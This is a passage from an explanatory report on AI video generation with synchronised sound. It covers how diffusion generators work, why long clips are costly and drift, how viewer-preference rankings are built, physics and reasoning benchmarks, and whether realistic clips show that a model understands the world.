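| Qualcomm IVD | 72.2 | 66.3 | 70.2 | 72.3 |
| OmniVChat | 54.5 | 36.9 | 44.8 | 48.9 |
| O-IN-Bench | 53.3 | 34.2 | 38.4 | 49.0 |

WeMM-Video scored higher on all three tests when it wrote out its reasoning, and the gain on O-IN-Bench was more than 10 points. In a live conversation, the user would have to wait for that reasoning. The table has no response times or human scores, so it doesn't show how useful these models would be in a real video call. Google has also released several newer models since Gemini 3 Flash.

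Some of the best conversational models can't yet use a camera. OpenAI said in July that it was working to add video and screen sharing to GPT-Live "soon", but in August its help pages still listed both only for the older Advanced mode. ChatGPT users who wanted to show the model something live had to go back to that turn-based system, which has much weaker reasoning. Google's Gemini Live already combined continuous conversation with a camera and screen sharing when GPT-Live launched, according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*.

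## Generating video with sound

Progress is easier to see in models that generate video and sound than in those covered in the last few sections, which take them as input. The famous clips of early 2024 were silent, while a model released in November 2026 makes 30 seconds of video with speech, effects and music in a single pass. But generators still often get physics and logic wrong, and researchers disagree about whether a realistic clip is evidence that the model understands the world.

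### From noise to video

Most current generators are diffusion models that work on a compressed version of the video. Suppose someone asks for five seconds of a glass falling in a kitchen, at 1,280 by 720 pixels (720p) and 24 frames per second. A typical system works like this:

1. **Compress.** Developers first train an encoder that shrinks real videos into a latent grid, a much smaller block of numbers, and a decoder that turns the grid back into pixels. In a common design, each position in the grid covers four frames and a square of eight by eight pixels, and holds 16 numbers. The 332 million colour values in a five-second clip become about 7 million numbers.
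2. **Start from noise.** To make a new video, the system fills a grid of that size with random numbers.
3. **Remove the noise.** A transformer estimates which way to change the numbers to make them more like a real video that fits the prompt. The system changes them slightly and repeats this, often around 50 times.
4. **Decode.** The decoder turns the finished grid into pixels.

In flow matching, a widely used form of diffusion, training minimises

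L = E ‖v(zₜ, t, c) − (ε − z₀)‖², where zₜ = (1 − t)z₀ + tε

Here z₀ is the latent grid of a real video, ε is a grid of random noise, and t is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much noise is in the mixture zₜ. The text description is c, v is the network's output, and E means the average over videos, noise samples and values of t. The network learns to estimate ε − z₀, the direction from the real video to the noise. To generate a video, the system starts from pure noise at t = 1 and takes small steps in the opposite direction.

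Many systems run the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerate the difference between the two results. This makes the video follow the prompt more closely but doubles the computation.

The formula has no term for gravity, or for a glass staying whole until it hits the floor, so a network learns such regularities only to the extent that they help it match its training videos.

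### Why long clips are expensive and drift

The transformer usually groups the latent positions into tokens that each cover four frames and 16 by 16 pixels. For a clip of s seconds at f frames per second, with a height of h pixels and a width of w, the number of tokens is

n = (s × f / 4) × (h / 16) × (w / 16)

At 720p and 24 frames per second, that is 21,600 tokens per second of video. Gemini uses 258 tokens to understand a second of video at high resolution because it can skip most of the frames, while a generator has to produce all of them.

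In the standard design, attention comparisons again grow with n². The table applies this to clips of different sizes.

| Clip, at 24 frames per second | Tokens | Comparisons, relative to first row |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds, 720p | 108,000 | 1 |
| 15 seconds, 720p | 324,000 | 9 |
| 30 seconds, 720p | 648,000 | 36 |
| 30 seconds, 1080p | 1,458,000 | 182 |
| 2 hours, 1080p | 350 million | 10.5 million |

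Developers avoid part of this cost by generating a smaller picture and enlarging it with a separate model. TechRepublic's *Google Upgrades Gemini AI Video* reports that Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash generates video at 360p or 720p, and that the 1080p and 4K versions are upscaled. Google charges developers about $0.03 per second at 360p and $0.10 at 720p, or about 3.3 times as much for four times as many pixels.

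Limits on clip length are partly business decisions. The first Gemini Omni model, from May 2026, made clips of up to ten seconds. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, quotes Google's Nicole Brichtova, who called the limit "a decision based on a desire to get it into more hands". That is consistent with high computing costs, because shorter clips let the same hardware serve more people.

A system can also make a long video in pieces, generating each one from the end of the last, but the video tends to drift as errors build up. If a face comes out slightly wrong in one piece, the model bases the next piece on that face. Things that leave the picture are also a problem. If the camera turns from the broken glass to the window for two seconds and then back, a model that receives only the last second of video has no record of where the shards were, so it has to invent them again.

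*Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control* (Nangia and Fortin, 2026) reports that earlier Google models extended a scene from its final second, while version 1.1 can use up to ten seconds of earlier footage. That would solve the problem with the shards, unless the camera stayed on the window for 15 seconds. Google also says that version 1.2 drifts less, but the coverage in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026) doesn't include a measurement of how much less.

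### Two ways to add sound

The older method is to generate a silent video, then have a second model generate a soundtrack to fit it. The second model can time a crash to the moment a glass hits the floor, but it can't change the video, so it can't fix a character's lip movements if they don't match the words.

Joint generation produces video and sound at once. Sand.ai, a Chinese start-up, explains in *MAGI-2* (2026) that its model processes text, video and audio tokens in one sequence, so that movement, lips and sound develop together. The lips and words can adjust to each other while the clip is still partly noise.

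Joint generation seems to help most with speech. *VABench* (2026), a test of video generators with sound, gives speech-clarity scores of 2.55 for Google's Veo 3, 2.40 for Alibaba's Wan 2.5 and 2.37 for OpenAI's Sora 2, all of which generate sound with the video. Six combinations that appear to add the sound afterwards scored between 1.88 and 2.22. The advantage disappeared on artistry, where two of those combinations, both built on the Kling video model, scored 3.84, level with Wan 2.5 and ahead of Sora 2 at 3.74. The systems use different video models as well as different methods, so the scores can't show exactly how much joint generation contributes.

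Speech synthesisers that work without video usually predict a series of sound codes from the text, as Qwen's Talker does, or use diffusion to produce a spectrogram. A short recording can set the voice. In a video, the speech also has to suit the speaker's face, the room and the pace of the scene. The same techniques could make a real person appear to say things they never said. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni*, the company held back the model's ability to change speech in existing videos at launch while it tested how to offer this responsibly.

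Music generators use similar methods but have to maintain a structure for minutes, for example by repeating a chorus. When a video is made in short clips, a tune generated with one clip will probably not continue in the next, so for a longer film it is more practical to make one piece of music for the whole scene. Google DeepMind offers a separate music model, Lyria, while MAGI-2 can generate music together with a clip.

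### From silent clips to 30 seconds with sound

Sora's one-minute previews of February 2024 were longer than the clips some later models can generate. Gemini Omni Flash's limit rose from 10 seconds in version 1.1 to 15 in version 1.2, and MAGI-2, released in November 2026, reaches 30.

Sound has changed more. OpenAI added synchronised dialogue and sound effects to its Sora video models in September 2025 (OpenAI, *Sora 2 is here*, 2025). By July 2026, the Chinese company MiniMax had launched H3, which produces 2K video with stereo sound (Li, *MiniMax H3 pairs 2K video with native stereo audio*, 2026). MAGI-2 generates video with dialogue, effects, background sound and music, and uses upscaling to deliver the video at 1080p and 25 frames per second.

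Users also have much more control than in 2024, when they mostly relied on a written prompt. MAGI-2 accepts up to ten pictures, five videos and five sound recordings as references, and users can set when the shots change. With Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, users can make successive changes without starting again, and Google says the model leaves the rest of the clip alone. Nangia also gives a price 30 percent below that of the previous version.

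*视频模型黑马杀到全球第一，30秒长镜头一次生成，价格打到Seedance 1/10* (智东西, 2026) describes a reporter's test of MAGI-2 before its release. The prompt described an astronaut who floats across a space station, watches a daughter on a video call and reaches out to touch the screen. The astronaut's face, suit and badges stayed the same for 30 seconds, and small details such as a sticker on the girl's forehead survived several changes of view. This was only one scene, and viewers have little experience of how things should move in weightlessness. But the video told a continuous story with a consistent character, which five-second clips could not do.

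### What viewers prefer

Independent rankings show people two clips made from the same prompt or picture, without naming the models, and ask which they prefer. The votes produce Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, the chance that a viewer prefers its clip is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The table shows selected results from late October 2026 in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, which ranks models that turn a picture into a video with sound. A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64 percent of their comparisons.

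| Model | Released | Rating | Price per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3, at 768p | July 2026 | 1140 | $4.80 |
| FLUX 3 Max, at 720p | October 2026 | 1138 | $2.55 |
| Seedance 2.5 (ByteDance) | July 2026 | 1138 | $34.12 |
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 (Google) | August 2026 | 1132 | $9.12 |
| Veo 3.1 (Google) | January 2026 | 1028 | $24.00 |
| Kling 3.0 | February 2026 | 1000 | $10.08 |

The top seven models have overlapping margins of error, so the ranking has no clear leader. Viewers would prefer MiniMax H3 to Veo 3.1, which is about six months older, in roughly two of every three comparisons. They rated H3 at 768p, so its rating does not reflect its 2K output. Price has little to do with quality among the top models. Seedance 2.5, for example, costs 13 times as much as FLUX 3 Max.

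MAGI-2 arrived after these results. *Sand.ai's MAGI-2 Makes 30 Seconds of 1080p Video With Sound* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it tied for first place among picture-to-video models with a rating of 1163. That rating probably comes from a newer version of the ranking, as Sand.ai's own figures do, so it shouldn't be compared directly with H3's, which is 23 points lower. In the newer ranking, MAGI-2 averaged 152 points more than the preview Sand.ai released three months earlier, which means viewers would prefer MAGI-2 about 71 percent of the time. MAGI-2 has four times as many parameters as the preview and was trained on three times as much data.

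The top-ranked model changes quickly. Runway (2025) announced in December 2025 that its Gen-4.5 was first on Artificial Analysis's text-to-video ranking. In June 2026, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 were tied for first on Artificial Analysis's *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, 117 points above Veo 3.1. In a separate public vote run by Arena (2026), Google was first in March with 1381 points, but by May ByteDance had 1457 and Google's best model had 1372. In mid-November, Seedance 2.0 and 2.5 were only sixth and seventh in Arena's ranking (IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026)).

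These ratings are good evidence that clips have become more attractive and convincing, but weaker evidence of accuracy, because a viewer may prefer the more beautiful of two clips even if a glass in it falls too slowly.

### Tests of physics and reasoning

Physics-IQ, which Motamed, Culp and colleagues published in 2025, compares generated videos with real experiments. The researchers filmed 66 scenes, such as falling objects and flowing liquids, twice each from three angles. A model receives either the first three seconds or a single frame, and generates the next five seconds. The score is based on comparing where, when and how much things move in the generated and real videos. A score of 100 means the generated video differs from the real one no more than the two real recordings differ from each other.

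No model in the first round reached 30. Sora scored about 10, although its videos were the hardest to tell from real ones. Its low score is partly unfair because it received only one frame, which doesn't show how fast anything is moving. Even so, the result shows that a clip can look real and still be a poor prediction of what would happen.

VideoPhy-2, from the same year, relies on human judgement instead. Bansal, Peng and colleagues asked people whether clips of everyday actions and sports followed both the prompt and common-sense physics. On the hardest prompts, the best model's clips did both only 22 percent of the time.

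*How Far Are Video Models from True Multimodal Reasoning?* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced CLVG-Bench, a newer test that also covers reasoning. It has more than 1,000 tasks in 47 subcategories. Each task gives a model a mix of text, pictures, sound and video, and human annotators decide whether the resulting clip passes. The table shows the pass rates for three of the six categories.

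| Model | Reference inputs | Physical simulation | Perception | Logical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | Video, sound, images | 63.5 | 43.4 | 21.3 |
| Sora 2 | Video, images | 48.9 | 45.9 | 39.0 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | Images | 46.9 | 36.0 | 16.3 |
| Seedance 1.5 | Images | 37.5 | 40.0 | 8.8 |
| Wan 2.2 14B, open | Images | 39.0 | 16.0 | 11.3 |

Models that accept different inputs faced different sets of tasks, so only the last three rows are directly comparable. This may explain why Sora 2 has the highest score for logic even though Zhang and colleagues report success rates below 25 percent on logical tasks. The percentages are consistent with samples of about 80 to 100 clips per category, which would give each a margin of error of up to about ten points.

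The researchers then had a language model, Seed 2.0 Pro, study each task and rewrite the instructions before the generator started. Seedance 2.0's pass rate rose from 21.3 to 49.0 percent on logic, but only from 63.5 to 70.3 percent on physics. Many of its logic failures therefore came from not working out what to show, which the language model could do beforehand. The remaining physics failures are harder to fix by rewriting the instructions, perhaps because words can convey that the glass should bounce but not exactly how.

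The hardest tasks required a conversation. In one, the video model plays a teacher helping a learner name the colour of a car on a card. The learner wrongly says "blue", and the next clip should gently correct them. The best generators succeeded less than 10 percent of the time on the first turn and never on the second, which is unsurprising because current generators are not built to hold conversations. With the language model's help, they completed 26 and 34 percent of the conversations.

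CLVG-Bench also lacks a human baseline. Several of its researchers work at ByteDance, which makes Seedance, and they used Seedance 2.0 to create reference videos for the test, which might have given that model an advantage. The results described here for the three tests don't include Gemini Omni, MiniMax H3 or MAGI-2, so the newest models may do better.

Zhang and colleagues' attempt to automate the marking shows why the physics in generated video is hard to improve. They had a model judge videos for physical and logical faults and compared its judgments with those of human annotators. Its F1 score was 65.6 with simple instructions and 79.4 with longer ones, which included a warning not to mistake an object moving away from the camera for one that is shrinking. A program can check code almost perfectly, but a video generator trained to satisfy this judge would also learn from the judge's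 many mistakes, so weaknesses in understanding video hold back generation too.

### Does realistic video show understanding?

Some argue that video generators learn how the physical world works because they have to predict what happens in it. To continue a video of a falling glass convincingly, a model needs some internal representation of the glass, the floor and the fall. OpenAI wrote in its Sora 2 announcement that simple behaviours such as object permanence, where things continue to exist when out of sight, had emerged in the original Sora as training was scaled up. It expected video models to be critical for training AI that deeply understands the physical world.

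Some generators can also solve puzzles by drawing the solution. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that Veo 3 solved 78 percent of small mazes in at least one of ten attempts, compared with 14 percent for Veo 2. 量子位's *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一* (2026) describes how MAGI-2, given a picture of a sudoku grid and an instruction, produced a video in which the correct numbers appeared one after another. Sand.ai said it had turned off automatic prompt rewriting and no language model had supplied the answer.

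The sudoku demonstration came from the developer, which reported no success rate and may have chosen the best of many attempts. A model is very unlikely to solve a sudoku by luck, but solving one would show that it can follow abstract rules, which is different from knowing how objects behave.

The evidence against video generators having learned physical laws comes from their failures in unfamiliar situations. In 2024, Kang, Yue and colleagues trained video generators on simulations of moving and colliding balls, where the correct result is known exactly. The models were almost perfect at speeds and sizes like those in training but failed outside that range, and making them larger did not solve the problem. They seemed to imitate the most similar training example, matching its colour before its size or speed, instead of applying a general law of motion.

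The kitchen clip can be used to test the same idea. Glasses that fall in films usually break, so a model that imitates common scenes may show the object breaking even if someone asks for a glass that falls on a thick carpet, or a plastic cup that looks like glass. LeCun's objection to predicting pixels also gives some reason to doubt that such a model learns physics, but it concerns how efficiently a model learns and does not prove that it can't learn physics.

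The two sides partly mean different things by "understanding". Good generators clearly contain information about how ordinary scenes unfold, since they pass almost two thirds of Zhang and colleagues' physical tasks. There is much weaker evidence that they have general rules they can apply to new situations. They also have trouble using this information for other tasks, since skill at generating video has transferred only weakly to answering questions about it. A realistic clip alone is therefore poor evidence of understanding. Repeated success after someone changes the material, weight or speed would be much better evidence, but developers' demonstrations rarely include it.

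### Short clips, scenes and films

For short clips, generation has mostly kept up with expectations and in some ways exceeded them. The Sora preview that amazed people in 2024 was silent and closed to the public. Many companies now sell clips with synchronised speech, starting at a few dollars a minute. Clip length has lagged, and even MAGI-2's 30 seconds is half of what OpenAI showed almost three years earlier. The physics would also disappoint anyone who expected "simulators of the physical world" in the near future.

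Video models can produce full scenes, but usually with a person in charge. In CLVG-Bench's script-continuation category, Seedance 2.0 passed 67.6 percent of the time. If each shot in a ten-shot scene had that chance of success, independently of the others, all ten would succeed at the first attempt only 2 percent of the time. An editor who could reject bad shots would need an average of 1.5 attempts per shot, although the accepted shots might not match one another. The same model can therefore be useful to a film-maker but disappointing to someone who wants a finished scene from one prompt.

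Feature-length films are much further away, mainly because the characters, places, voices and plot have to stay consistent throughout. A two-hour film is 240 clips of the maximum length, and none of the rankings or tests above measures consistency across that many clips. Price is a smaller obstacle. MAGI-2 costs 0.5 yuan per second, so two hours would cost 3,600 yuan, or roughly $500, and even ten attempts at every shot would cost far less than an ordinary film. The companies behind these models gave no date for a film made from a single prompt, but people who inferred from the 2024 clips that such films would soon follow were too optimistic.
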